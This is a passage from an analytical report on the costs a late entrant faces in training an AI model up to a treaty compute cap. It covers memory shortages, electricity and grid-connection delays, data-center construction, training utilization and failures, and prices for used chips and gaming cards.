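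*SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) gives the M15X date, and SK hynix (2026) gives the Yongin date. TrendForce's forecasts for stacking, the step that connects memory dies into a single unit, together amount to growth of 42%. Over the same period, TrendForce expects capacity for packaging memory with processors to grow by 83%, so memory could limit accelerator output more than packaging does in 2027.

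More factories won't increase supply in proportion. SK hynix says newer HBM takes more production steps, while each move to finer manufacturing adds fewer bits than it used to (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company also plans to construct new buildings early but install equipment only as demand requires, which reduces the risk of a glut.

If chip designers use less memory per chip, the same supply is enough for more chips. TrendForce expects stacks of eight memory dies to overtake stacks of twelve in the second half of 2027. The same number of dies makes 50% more eight-die stacks than twelve-die stacks. Memory in the shorter stacks costs 10% to 20% more per gigabyte, because each stack still needs its own base die, as 박 (2026) explains in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. But each shorter stack holds a third less memory, so it costs 20% to 27% less overall.

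This change is better suited to training than to running models. A training run under the compute cap leaves most of its cluster's memory capacity unused, and a shorter stack can keep the same wide connection to the processor. The change would hurt training more if designers also cut bandwidth, as Nvidia has reportedly done for HBM4.

### What the shortage adds to the price

Most of the extra demand for memory comes from running models. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) attributes this demand to a shift from training large models toward AI agents, and raises the company's forecast for the 2027 memory market from $843 billion to more than $1.28 trillion. The demand still raises the price of a capped training run, because training and running models use the same accelerators. A training team can choose an older chip with less memory, such as the H100,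 but H100 rents also rose in 2026.

The table uses the B200 to show roughly how large the increase is. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 works out at about $1.90 per gigabit of HBM. Only that price rises in the table, including the cost of memory lost when packages fail. The other assumptions are the same as before, for an owner who borrows at 7%.

| HBM price per gigabit | Cost of making a B200 | Owner's hourly cost if Nvidia adds only the extra cost to its $40,000 price | Owner's hourly cost if Nvidia keeps its 84% margin |
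|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | $6,400 | $2.52 | $2.52 |
| $3.70 | $9,900 | $2.64 | $3.26 |
| $5.50 | $13,300 | $2.76 | $3.99 |

At TrendForce's average price, the multiplier is between 1.05 and 1.3, depending on how much Nvidia raises its price. A multiplier of 1.6 would require both the highest HBM4 price and an unchanged margin, and Nvidia expects its margin to slip. Ordinary server memory adds a little more. With 256 gigabytes per accelerator, a price rise of $1 per gigabit adds about $2,000 to the purchase, or 7 cents an hour.

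The effect could reverse when supply catches up. According to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter that ended in early September, so it charged almost eight times its production cost. Competition could push memory prices down far, but the long contracts make that unlikely before 2028.

For a buyer in 2027, a reasonable range for the cost multiplier is 1.0 to 1.3, with 1.1 the most likely value. The low end is for a chip with less memory, or one whose maker bought the memory under an older contract. The earlier allowance for a 20% rise in chip prices covers much of the same increase, so a budget should use only the larger of the two multipliers. The memory multiplier doesn't apply to renters, because market rents already reflect the shortage. At the top of the range, the baseline cost of a 10^24 FLOP run rises from $2.1 million to $2.7 million, and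 that of a 10^26 FLOP run from $211 million to $274 million.

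## Electricity, grid connections and data-center construction

Even if chips were free, a training run up to the compute cap would still need electricity and a building with cooling. The electricity costs little, but connecting a large new site to the grid can take years, so the obstacle for a late entrant is mainly delay rather than expense. This obstacle becomes serious only at the higher caps.

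### How much electricity a capped run uses

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and the equipment around it needs power too. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a formula for the whole site:

power = chip's rated power × number of chips × 1.82 × 1.14

The factor of 1.82 covers the rest of the server and the network. The factor of 1.14 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the building divided by the power that reaches the computers. Cooling accounts for most of the difference between the two. Specialized AI sites in the United States had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, while the average for all US data centers was 1.43.

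The formula gives 1.45 kilowatts per H100. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 702,000 GPU-hours, so it uses about 1,020 megawatt-hours. At $80 per megawatt-hour, this electricity costs $82,000, or 4% of the $2.1 million baseline.

A grid connection has to supply enough power for the hottest days, when cooling needs the most. For sites with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.4. At the same PUE, an H100 site needs 1.78 kilowatts per chip. The table is based on a 100-day run.

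| Cap | Electricity used | Cost at $80 per megawatt-hour | H100s | Typical power | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,020 MWh | $82,000 | 290 | 0.42 MW | 0.52 MW |
| 10^25 | 10,200 MWh | $820,000 | 2,900 | 4.2 MW | 5.2 MW |
| 10^26 | 102,000 MWh | $8.2 million | 29,000 | 42 MW | 52 MW |

Epoch AI equates a gigawatt with roughly a million US homes, so the smallest of these sites uses about as much power as 400 homes and the largest about as much as 42,000.

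The figures are probably a little high, because chips rarely draw their full rated power throughout a run. Epoch AI also models the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site owned by a large US cloud company, assuming it uses 71% of its capacity on average. In that model, electricity makes up about 7% of the total. The share is higher than 4% mainly because the model counts only the owner's costs, while the baseline rent of $3 an hour includes a profit.

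### What would be left to pay if chips were free

Renting data-center space costs more than the electricity. CBRE, a large property firm, forecasts in its *Midyear Outlook* (2026) that US data-center rents will be above $215 per kilowatt per month for tenants who need 250 to 500 kilowatts. The 290 H100s and their servers fall in that range, drawing about 370 kilowatts before cooling. The table also includes servers, network and storage at the earlier assumption of $15,000 per chip, spread over five years with interest and repairs.

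| Part of a 10^24 run | Cost | Share of the $2.1 million baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $82,000 | 4% |
| Space in a data center | $263,000 | 12% |
| Servers, network and storage | $359,000 | 17% |
| Total with free chips | $704,000 | 33% |

Free chips would cut the baseline price by about two-thirds. If the servers were free as well, the price would still be about $345,000. Both of these minimum prices rise roughly in proportion to the compute cap, although landlords price larger spaces separately.

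A team that needs space for only one run may pay more than this. Landlords usually want leases of a year or longer, and leasing 370 kilowatts for a year costs about $960,000. After the run, the team would have to find another use for the space or pass the lease on.

### Better efficiency lowers the floor

A chip that does more operations per watt reduces the electricity bill for a capped run and the cost of renting space and cooling, since landlords charge by the kilowatt. Estimates of the rate of improvement differ. For systems several years away, Epoch AI assumes that speed per watt will grow 26% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts hardware improvement at roughly 40% a year, and the earlier figure from Del Sozzo and colleagues is 55%.

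The next table projects each rate for ten years. It assumes that electricity prices stay the same and that all other costs per operation fall in line with a 40% annual gain in speed per dollar.

| Growth in speed per watt | Electricity for a 10^24 run after ten years | Electricity's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a year | $8,100 | 10% |
| 40% a year | $2,800 | 4% |
| 55% a year | $1,000 | 1% |

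Electricity's share of training cost grows only if chips improve faster per dollar than per watt. The latest chips show little sign of this. Compared with the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the B300 is about 1.45 times as fast per watt, and the closely related GB300 is about 1.4 times as fast per dollar.

Electricity's share of the rental price grows when the same chip gets cheaper, because the chip still draws the same power. An H100 uses about 12 cents of electricity an hour, which is 4% of an hourly rent of $3 and 12% of a rent of $1. If sellers' margins fall or owners sell off older chips at a discount, electricity and space will make up a larger share of late entrants' costs than they do now.

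Rising construction costs offset some of the gains in efficiency. According to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, the cost of building a data center has risen 21% per megawatt since late 2024, while prices in general have risen about 5%.

### Power prices differ more than the cost of a run

Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, lists average 2024 electricity prices from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and adds a figure for energy-intensive industry in Pakistan.

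| Country or region | Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity for a 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 4.7 cents | $48,000 |
| United States and India | 6.3 cents | $64,000 |
| China | 7.7 cents | $78,000 |
| European Union | 11.5 cents | $117,000 |
| Pakistan | 13.5 cents | $138,000 |

Energy-intensive industries in the EU still paid about twice the US price for electricity in 2025, and over 50% more than those in China and India, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*.

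Electricity in Pakistan costs almost three times as much as in Norway, but the difference adds only $90,000 to the run, about 4% of the baseline. Relative to a price of $80 per megawatt-hour, the cost multiplier ranges from 0.98 in Norway to 1.03 in Pakistan. A small site may not get an industrial rate, and at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour the multiplier would be 1.06. Doubling the $80 price would raise the multiplier to only 1.04.

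### What a new site costs to build

CBRE puts the average cost of the most demanding US data centers at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt. Across the United States and Canada, costs excluding chips range from $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reported in CRE Daily. Power equipment is the largest item, at 21% of the cost, and the price of switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, has risen 60%.

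Costs have risen less for conventional data centers. *Stabilisation for traditional data centres, while AI costs are still to be*, from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, reports that the cost per watt of an air-cooled cloud site rose 5.5% in the firm's 2025 index, after rising 9.0% the year before. It finds that costs for AI sites still vary too widely for a global benchmark.

Costs also differ between countries. TechNode Global reports Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 estimates for Asia, and KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) covers Europe. KPMG's figures are for cloud sites and exclude substations and the tenant's fitting-out, so an AI site would cost more. The Spanish figure below is the sum of $6.7 million for construction and $3.5 million for equipment.

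| Place | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | $6.5 million |
| China | $7.1 million |
| Vietnam | $7.2 million |
| Spain (cloud site) | $10.2 million |
| South Korea | $10.6 million |
| Singapore | $14.4 million |
| Japan | $16 million |

KPMG finds that equipment costs nearly the same across Europe because a few global manufacturers supply it. Construction costs differ mostly because of labour, planning rules and competition among contractors.

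At $15 million per megawatt of computing load, a new site for a 100-day run would cost about $5.6 million at a cap of 10^24, $56 million at 10^25 and $560 million at 10^26. Each is more than twice the baseline cost of the run. But a data center lasts for many years, so Epoch AI's model converts the construction cost into a yearly charge of 13% of that cost, which covers repayment and a return on the money. At that rate, 100 days at the smallest site would cost about $200,000, compared with $86,000 at Taiwan's construction cost and $212,000 at Japan's. The difference between the two countries is about 6% of the run's baseline cost, so construction costs alone are a weak reason to prefer one country over another.

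### Waiting for the grid

A developer can put up the building much faster than the grid operator can supply it with power in many places.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Constructing a data center | 1–2 years |
| Connecting to the grid in core US markets | 2–4 years, but more than 10 in some places |
| Connecting to the grid in the European Union | 2–10 years, depending on the country |
| Connecting in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin | 7–10 years on average |
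| Delivery of a large power transformer in the US | About 2.5 years on average, but up to 4 for the largest |

The construction times and European waits come from the IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025). Area Development gives the usual US wait, citing CBRE. The transformer figures come from a mid-2025 survey in Power Magazine and an estimate in pv magazine USA (2026).

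Governments and grid operators have also restricted new sites. The Next Web's *63% of Europe’s new data centre capacity is now going somewhere other* (2026) reports that Denmark's grid operator paused new connections after requests reached 60 gigawatts, compared with the country's peak demand of about 7 gigawatts. Ireland ended its moratorium in December 2025, but a new data center must have enough generating capacity of its own to match its full grid connection. Most of the Netherlands bans sites with more than 70 megawatts of computing load. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would draw about 37 megawatts if it took 100 days, but finishing in 50 days would require about twice the power and exceed that limit.

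Waits for grid connections are much shorter in Belgium, Italy, Portugal, Spain and the Nordic countries, and companies have moved there. AI-focused cloud providers signed contracts for 420 megawatts in Europe, mostly in the Nordics, in the second quarter of 2026, up from 89 megawatts a year earlier.

Small sites avoid some of these problems. A half-megawatt site needs only a distribution transformer, the kind that supplies ordinary commercial buildings. Power Magazine reports that these have become easier to get, while large units remain scarce. But small connections can still take a long time. *Grid connection*, a guide from the British law firm Slaughter and May, reports that local grid operators in the Netherlands had about 14,000 applications for a total of 9 gigawatts in 2025. The average application was for 0.64 megawatts, close to what a 10^24 run needs. In the worst areas, applicants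 can wait up to ten years.

A developer can also generate power on site. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a reliable gas-powered site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. A 10^24 run would need 0.7 to 0.9 megawatts of capacity, which a few ordinary generators can provide. A 10^26 run would need 68 to 88 megawatts. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route to power for large sites while turbines are scarce.

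A buyer who plans to build should secure the grid connection before ordering chips. The B200 in the earlier example loses $8,000 in value each year, whether or not it has power. If the connection takes two to four years and speed per dollar grows 40% a year, the same money will buy two to nearly four times as much computing when the connection is ready. A long wait therefore lowers the hardware bill but delays when the state or firm can train at the cap.

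### Using space that already exists

A run of 10^24 FLOP doesn't need a new building. Many research universities have computing centers with a megawatt or more of power, and could make room by retiring old machines or pausing other work. The 290 H100s fit into 37 eight-chip servers that each draw about 10 kilowatts. An older room might have enough cooling for only one server per rack, in which case the cluster would need about 37 racks. Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems would be a poor fit, because they put 72 chips in one rack, which draws roughly 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A university could buy Blackwell chips in eight-chip servers instead.

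Commercial data centers regularly rent out spaces of this size, but empty space is hard to find in the United States. Only 1.4% was vacant in the second half of 2025, a record low, and CBRE expects tenants to lease 80% of the space under construction in 2026 before it opens. Europe has more room, with 6.4% vacant in the five largest markets in the second quarter of 2026. The Next Web reports a vacancy forecast of 19% for the rest of Europe by the end of the year.

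A team can also run fewer chips for longer. Over a full year, a 10^24 run needs 80 H100s and 0.14 megawatts at peak, and a 10^25 run needs 800 H100s and 1.4 megawatts. The second is small enough for a large university center or a modest commercial lease. Finishing a 10^25 run in 100 days takes about 5 megawatts in one place, which requires planning but is still a small share of a modern data center's power.

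Finding a large enough site becomes an obstacle at 10^26 operations. A 100-day run on H100s would need 52 megawatts, which few organizations have to spare, and a year-long run would still need 14. Newer B300 chips would reduce the power needed for the 100-day run to about 35 megawatts with 16-bit numbers and about 17 with 8-bit numbers. A late entrant without a large site would probably have to rent part of someone else's. For example, the cloud company Nebius is building a 310-megawatt site at Lappeenranta in Finland, and the 100-day H100 run would use about a sixth of it.

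If speed per watt grows 40% a year, in about seven years a 10^26 training run will need only as much power as a 10^25 run does now. At 26% a year, this will take ten years, which is about the wait for a new grid connection in Amsterdam. A state that applied for 50 megawatts there today might therefore need only 5 megawatts by the time it was connected.

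## How much of the hardware's speed a training team obtains

The baseline price of a capped run assumes 40% utilization, but several teams that trained their first large model in 2025 or 2026 got only 14% to 25%.

### How to measure utilization

Researchers usually report model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the arithmetic the model needs divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Training needs about six operations per parameter for each token, two to produce the output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those are counted.

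MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens) / (GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s)

Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, put the total at 6.74 × 10^24 because they also count attention, the step that compares each token with earlier ones. The run took about 6 million GPU-hours on chips with the same peak speed as an H100. At full speed, those chips would have performed 2.14 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the MFU was about 32%, based on the total that includes attention.

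*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes model FLOP utilization (MFU), which leaves out recomputation, from hardware FLOP utilization, which includes it. Under the draft treaty, hardware FLOP utilization would determine how soon a run reached the cap, and MFU would determine how much training it had done by then. Operators can also estimate utilization from the chip's activity counters, as *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) proposes, but the counters include padding and other work the model doesn't need.

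Published MFU figures are not always comparable because papers count attention differently. A token attends only to earlier tokens, so about half of the full attention calculation is unnecessary. The formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) counts the full calculation, while *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) counts only the necessary half. The difference is small for short passages, but for Apertus working on passages of 65,536 tokens, leaving out the unnecessary half would lower a reported MFU of 40% to 29%.

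A buyer also pays for hours when the cluster is restarting or repeating lost work. Goodput, or effective training time, is the share of elapsed time spent on steps that contribute to the final model. The utilization in the cost formula is therefore MFU multiplied by goodput. A team with an MFU of 41% and a goodput of 90% gets 37% of the peak speed it pays for.

### Where the speed goes

Even a few chips in one server fall well short of their peak speed, partly because they sit idle during small operations while data moves from memory. A Romanian team reached about 50% MFU with mid-sized models on four H100s, according to *Neurograf v1* (2026). Its smallest model, with 160 million parameters, used about an eighth of the peak because each step involved too little arithmetic to keep the chips busy.

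Larger clusters lose more time to communication. Chips that work on different parts of a batch have to combine their results before the next step, and chips that share a model have to exchange parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of this exchange at 10% to 15% on 64 GPUs. On a 512-GPU cluster, scattering a job across distant servers can make it two to three times slower.

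Engineers hide much of the communication delay by sending data while the chips calculate, but the two tasks can compete for the same circuits. Reflection AI found that one routine for rescaling numbers used so much of each chip that it delayed communication. Replacing the routine cut the time per training step by 10%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

A team can also split a model by layers, so that each group of chips handles one stage and passes its results to the next. Later stages sit idle while the first batch of work arrives, and earlier ones sit idle at the end. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the idle time as a fraction of the useful time:

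idle fraction = (stages − 1) / (slices per chip × pieces of work)

With four stages, one slice of the model on each chip and 16 pieces of work, the idle time is 3/16, or about 19%, of the useful time. Giving each chip two smaller slices from different parts of the model halves the idle time but requires more communication.

The whole cluster runs only as fast as its slowest chip. Meta found that a single faulty but working chip could slow down thousands of others, and that midday heat alone changed its cluster's speed by 1% to 2%.

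These losses grow with scale. When Apertus was trained on 4,096 GPUs, each GPU did 80% as much work as it would have in a cluster of 32. The speed at full scale, 723 tokens per second per GPU, implies an MFU of 33%, so the same software would have reached about 41% on 32 GPUs. A late entrant training with 10^24 FLOP would lose less, because it needs only about 1,000 H100s to finish in a month.

### Failures and restarts

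In ordinary large-scale training, one failed chip stops the whole job. The team has to detect the fault, replace the server if necessary, reload the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and repeat the work done since then.

Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, or one every 2.8 hours on average. Of these, 47 were planned. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the rest, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. Automation handled the interruptions with significant help from engineers only three times. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

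Meta has since improved on that record. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives an effective training time of 95% to 97% for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 rate was about 4.2, based on eight GPUs per server.

Restarts take longer for a newcomer. Reflection AI trained Beam, its first open-weight model, on 6,144 GB300s and recovered from failures 103 times in about three weeks. Training typically resumed after 9.7 minutes but took another 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal speed, so the company estimates that each restart sets training back roughly an hour in total. In 19 cases the job crashed again before regaining its speed. Goodput was 73% until the company relaunched the run with better fault detection, new alert settings and a different checkpoint schedule. It was 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

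The time between checkpoints is a compromise between saving too often and losing too much work. The Apertus team used a standard rule:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes 10 seconds and failures come eight hours apart, the best interval between saves is about 13 minutes, and an average failure loses about six and a half minutes of work.

The number of failures depends on the cluster's size and how well it is maintained. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, far worse than the newer rate. The table assumes that a job loses an hour with every restart.

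| H100 run | Failure rate | Time between failures | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips | Meta's 2026 rate | 3.5 days | 1% |
| 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips | One per 7.9 hours | 7.9 hours | 13% |
| 10^26 FLOP, 29,000 chips | Meta's 2026 rate | 2.9 hours | 35% |
| 10^26 FLOP, 100,000 chips | Meta's 2026 rate | 50 minutes | Almost all |

With 100,000 chips, failures would come faster than the team could recover from them, so the run needs software that lets most of the cluster continue while a failed group restarts. At the lowest cap, ordinary checkpoints are enough.

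Spare servers shorten the interruptions but add to the bill. At the Chinese company ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs, according to *Leto* (2026). Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for training and kept the others for replacements and less urgent jobs. A renter with no other use for such spares would pay for an eighth more chips than it trained on. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that each restart in the cloud can bring a fresh set of anonymous servers, so customers can't keep track of the bad ones. The Falcon developers ran test calculations at every start to find them.

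### Training that a team has to discard

Training can go wrong even when the hardware works. The loss, which measures the model's error, can rise sharply and stay high. The team then has to return to an earlier checkpoint, change the settings and train again.

Meta's OPT-175B run of 2021–22 is the best-documented example, because the company published the engineers' logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures, and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, on 992 A100s. The loss also diverged repeatedly, and the team usually responded by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and restarting from a healthy checkpoint. It also tried a different optimizer but switched back when progress soon stalled.

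The chips that trained OPT-175B each reached 147 trillion operations per second, or 47% of their peak, but utilization over the whole run was much lower. *opt 175b*, a web page on the run's efficiency, calculates from the dates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. The page's total of 4.3 × 10^23 operations is also about a third more than 300 billion tokens require, which suggests that it includes recomputation. If only the necessary arithmetic is counted, utilization over the full 56 to 63 days was about 19% to 21%.

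Later runs have been much steadier. Meta saw few jumps in the loss while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene. The Apertus team had no major jumps in its main 16-bit training. When it tried 8-bit numbers to save time, throughput rose 26%. But after about 300 billion tokens the loss jumped, and the team went back to 16-bit. If it discarded all of that work, it lost about 90,000 GPU-hours, worth $275,000 at $3 an hour. A late entrant that budgets for savings from 8-bit training should allow for the chance that it fails.

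### Experienced and new teams

The table separates speed during training from utilization over all the hours that a team counted or would have to pay for.

| Run | Type | Chips | MFU while training | Utilization over all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | Dense | Up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | About 37% |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | Dense | 992 A100s | About 34% | 19–21% |
| Gaperon-24B (France) | Dense | 256 H100s | 39% | 38% |
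| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | Dense | Up to 4,096 GH200s | 33% | 21% |
| Soofi S (Germany) | Sparse | Up to 512 B200s | no figure | 25% |
| EngGPT2 (Italy) | Sparse | Up to 512 A100s | 20–23% | no figure |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Sparse | 6,144 GB300s | 18–21% | 14% |

For Apertus, the last column uses the team's estimate that a well-prepared run would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. The recorded 6 million GPU-hours leave out failures, downtime and early problems. *Gaperon* (2025) gives 211,000 GPU-hours for 2 trillion tokens, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives 253,000 for Soofi S. The Beam figure is an average MFU of 18% multiplied by a goodput of 77%. It would be 15% if the 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work were excluded.

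The type of model explains more of the difference than the team's experience does. A small French public-sector team nearly matched Meta, while all three sparse models stayed at 25% or below. A sparse model sends each token to a few specialized parts, called experts, which often sit on different chips. This adds communication and leaves the chips less arithmetic to do while data moves between them. Very small models also use the hardware poorly. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median of 19% to 21% for a Turkish team that trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 400 H100s.

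Low utilization can be worth accepting under a compute cap if the model needs fewer operations. *EngGPT2* (2026) cites a sparse model with 3 billion active parameters that performs almost as well as a dense one with 14 billion. The sparse model needs about a fifth as many operations per token, so a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would probably choose it even if low utilization doubled the cost of each operation.

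Newer chips are also harder to use fully. At 21% utilization, each GB300 in the Beam run did about 470 trillion useful operations per second. That is only 18% more than an H100 did in the Llama 3 run, although the GB300's peak speed is 2.3 times as high. Much of the shortfall comes from Beam's sparse design, but applying the 40% baseline to the latest chips still overstates how much a newcomer would save by renting them.

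These figures probably overstate the speed that new teams obtain, since a team whose run fails has little reason to publish a report. Successful teams also leave out some of the computing time they use. The GPU-hours in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) exclude tests, discarded runs and retries. The Soofi S run lasted 50 days, and renting 512 chips for that whole period would have amounted to 614,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the recorded number.

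The government guide *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 1.376 million H100-hours and 6.1 trillion tokens for the American model Olmo 3.1, which implies that training ran at 24% of the chips' peak speed. Those hours equal 1,024 chips running for exactly 56 days, so they probably include all the time the cluster was reserved.

### Borrowed software, hired specialists and coding agents

Newcomers no longer have to write the basic training software. The Apertus, Soofi S and EngGPT2 teams used versions of Megatron, Nvidia's open-source training system, and Reflection AI built its own system from it. The Soofi team also copied a published Nvidia model design and took most of its data from public collections. The model's loss fell steadily throughout a run of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the lowest cap. Practical knowledge is spreading too. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026),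 a set of course slides, teaches supercomputer users how to launch a run and restart it automatically after failures.

Published recipes have done more to prevent failed training than to raise utilization. The remaining problems are often specific to one machine. At the Swiss supercomputing center, slow storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver made the speed of the Apertus run erratic, and a bug in the operating system crashed servers. The center's engineers and the suppliers fixed these problems together. A firm that rents from an experienced cloud company gets some of this work as part of the service.

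Specialists can pay for themselves even on a small run. The five engineers in the earlier example cost $750,000 for six months. If they raise utilization from 20% to 30%, they save $1.4 million on a run of 10^24 FLOP and $14 million on one of 10^25.

AI coding agents could replace some of these people, though there is little public evidence from large runs. *ASCEND* (2026) reports a test on two H200s in which an agent fixed a planted bug by correcting one line of code. The repaired job started 29 seconds after the failure. Agents can also help tune software and search logs, but they can't replace a bad cable or make a supplier fix a driver sooner. Reflection AI trained Beam in 2026, when coding agents were already widely used, and still got only 21% of the hardware's speed when the run was going steadily.

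### What to budget for

For a team as capable as Meta's, a reasonable cost multiplier is 1.0 to 1.1. For a competent new team, a reasonable range is 1.1 (36% utilization) to 2.5 (16%), with 1.6 (25%) the most likely value. Beam's 14% utilization is just below this range, but a smaller cluster would have fewer failures, and the company had fixed many of its restart problems by the end. None of the large runs came near the 50% utilization in MIRI's price estimate.

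A run of 10^24 FLOP, with a baseline price of $2.1 million, would cost between $2.3 million and $5.3 million across this range, most likely $3.4 million. Discarded runs and tests are extra and count toward the programme cost. The price of training a dense model on 1,000 older chips should be near the low end. At 10^26 FLOP, a first-time team would need tens of thousands of chips, several times as many as any newcomer in the table used. It should therefore plan for the upper half of the range, or about $340 million to $530 million.

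## Used data-center chips and consumer graphics cards

Second-hand data-center chips and Nvidia's gaming graphics cards were not great bargains for a late entrant in late 2026. Used H100s cost about as much per unit of speed as new B200s had a year earlier, while gaming cards cost more and are much harder to train on.

### What a unit of speed costs

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, reaches about 210 trillion when it adds up results in 32 bits, as training normally requires. The last column of the table gives the cost of electricity and data-center space for a whole run at 40% utilization, at the same rates as before ($80 per megawatt-hour and $215 per kilowatt per month).

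| Hardware | Price each | Price per trillion operations per second | Electricity and space for a 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used A100, lowest prices | $2,800–4,500 | $9–14 | $625,000 |
| Used A100, dealers' listings | $7,800–18,900 | $25–61 | $625,000 |
| Used H100 | $15,000–20,000 | $15–20 | $345,000 |
| RTX 5090 | about $6,000 | $29 | $1.3 million |
| B200, new in late 2025 | $40,000 | $18 | $220,000 |
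| B200, resold in September 2026 | $47,000–63,000 | $21–28 | $220,000 |

The A100 prices are the least certain. The low range comes from a reseller's blog post in April, Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026). The high range comes from listings that Philpot collected in early 2026 (*Used GPUs for AI*). Laurent cautions in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) that such figures are mostly asking prices, which vary with the card's condition and the type of seller. An A100 bought for $3,600 and rented out at $1.30 an hour would earn back its price in about four months, so the cheapest cards are probably bare or untested boards, or come in very small lots.

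The other prices are more recent. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* gives the range for the H100. A standard RTX 5090 cost $5,090 in September, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). By mid-November, the cheapest air-cooled cards cost at least three times the $1,999 list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Silicon Data found B200s reselling at 158% of their launch price about a year after they began shipping, according to 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026). The table applies that percentage to a launch price of $30,000 to $40,000.

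Most buyers need whole servers. Philpot puts a used server with eight H100s at $150,000 to $180,000 and a new one with eight B300s at about $500,000. The used server costs $19 to $23 per trillion operations per second and the new one costs $28, so buying used saves 18% to 32%. The saving is larger for a team that can't use the new chip well. If the new server ran at the 21% utilization reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* and the used one ran at 40%, the used server would cost less than half as much per unit of useful speed, though much of Beam's shortfall came from its sparse design.

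### Why old chips kept their value

Equipment loses value as it wears out and as better equipment arrives. If new chips offer 40% more speed per dollar each year, an old chip's price has to fall about 29% a year to compete. At that rate, an H100 that cost $30,000 in early 2023 would have been worth about $9,200 by August 2026. Accountants spreading the cost evenly over five years would have valued it at $9,000. Used H100s were selling for about twice that.

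Many people had expected an even steeper fall. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that AI chips have a useful life of two to three years, and that large technology companies inflate their profits by spreading the cost over five or six years. He estimated that this would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (박, 2026, *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*). Even Nvidia's Jensen Huang joked that "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the H100's generation, once the newer Blackwell chips shipped in volume (Introl, *Secondary GPU Markets*).

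*AI Chip Lifespans*, from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, gives the economic argument for a fall in used-chip prices. When Tesla cut the price of its new cars, used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year, because few people will buy a used car for the price of a new one. Each new generation of chips lowers the value of used chips in a similar way, even if Nvidia never cuts a price, because it gives buyers more speed for the money.

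The argument assumes that buyers can get the new chips. In 2026 they often couldn't, and the cost of renting an H100 rose. CITP put it at $2.10 an hour in December 2025. By September 2026 it was $3.28, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The two figures come from different price series, but prices for the one-year contracts in the earlier table also rose from January to April.

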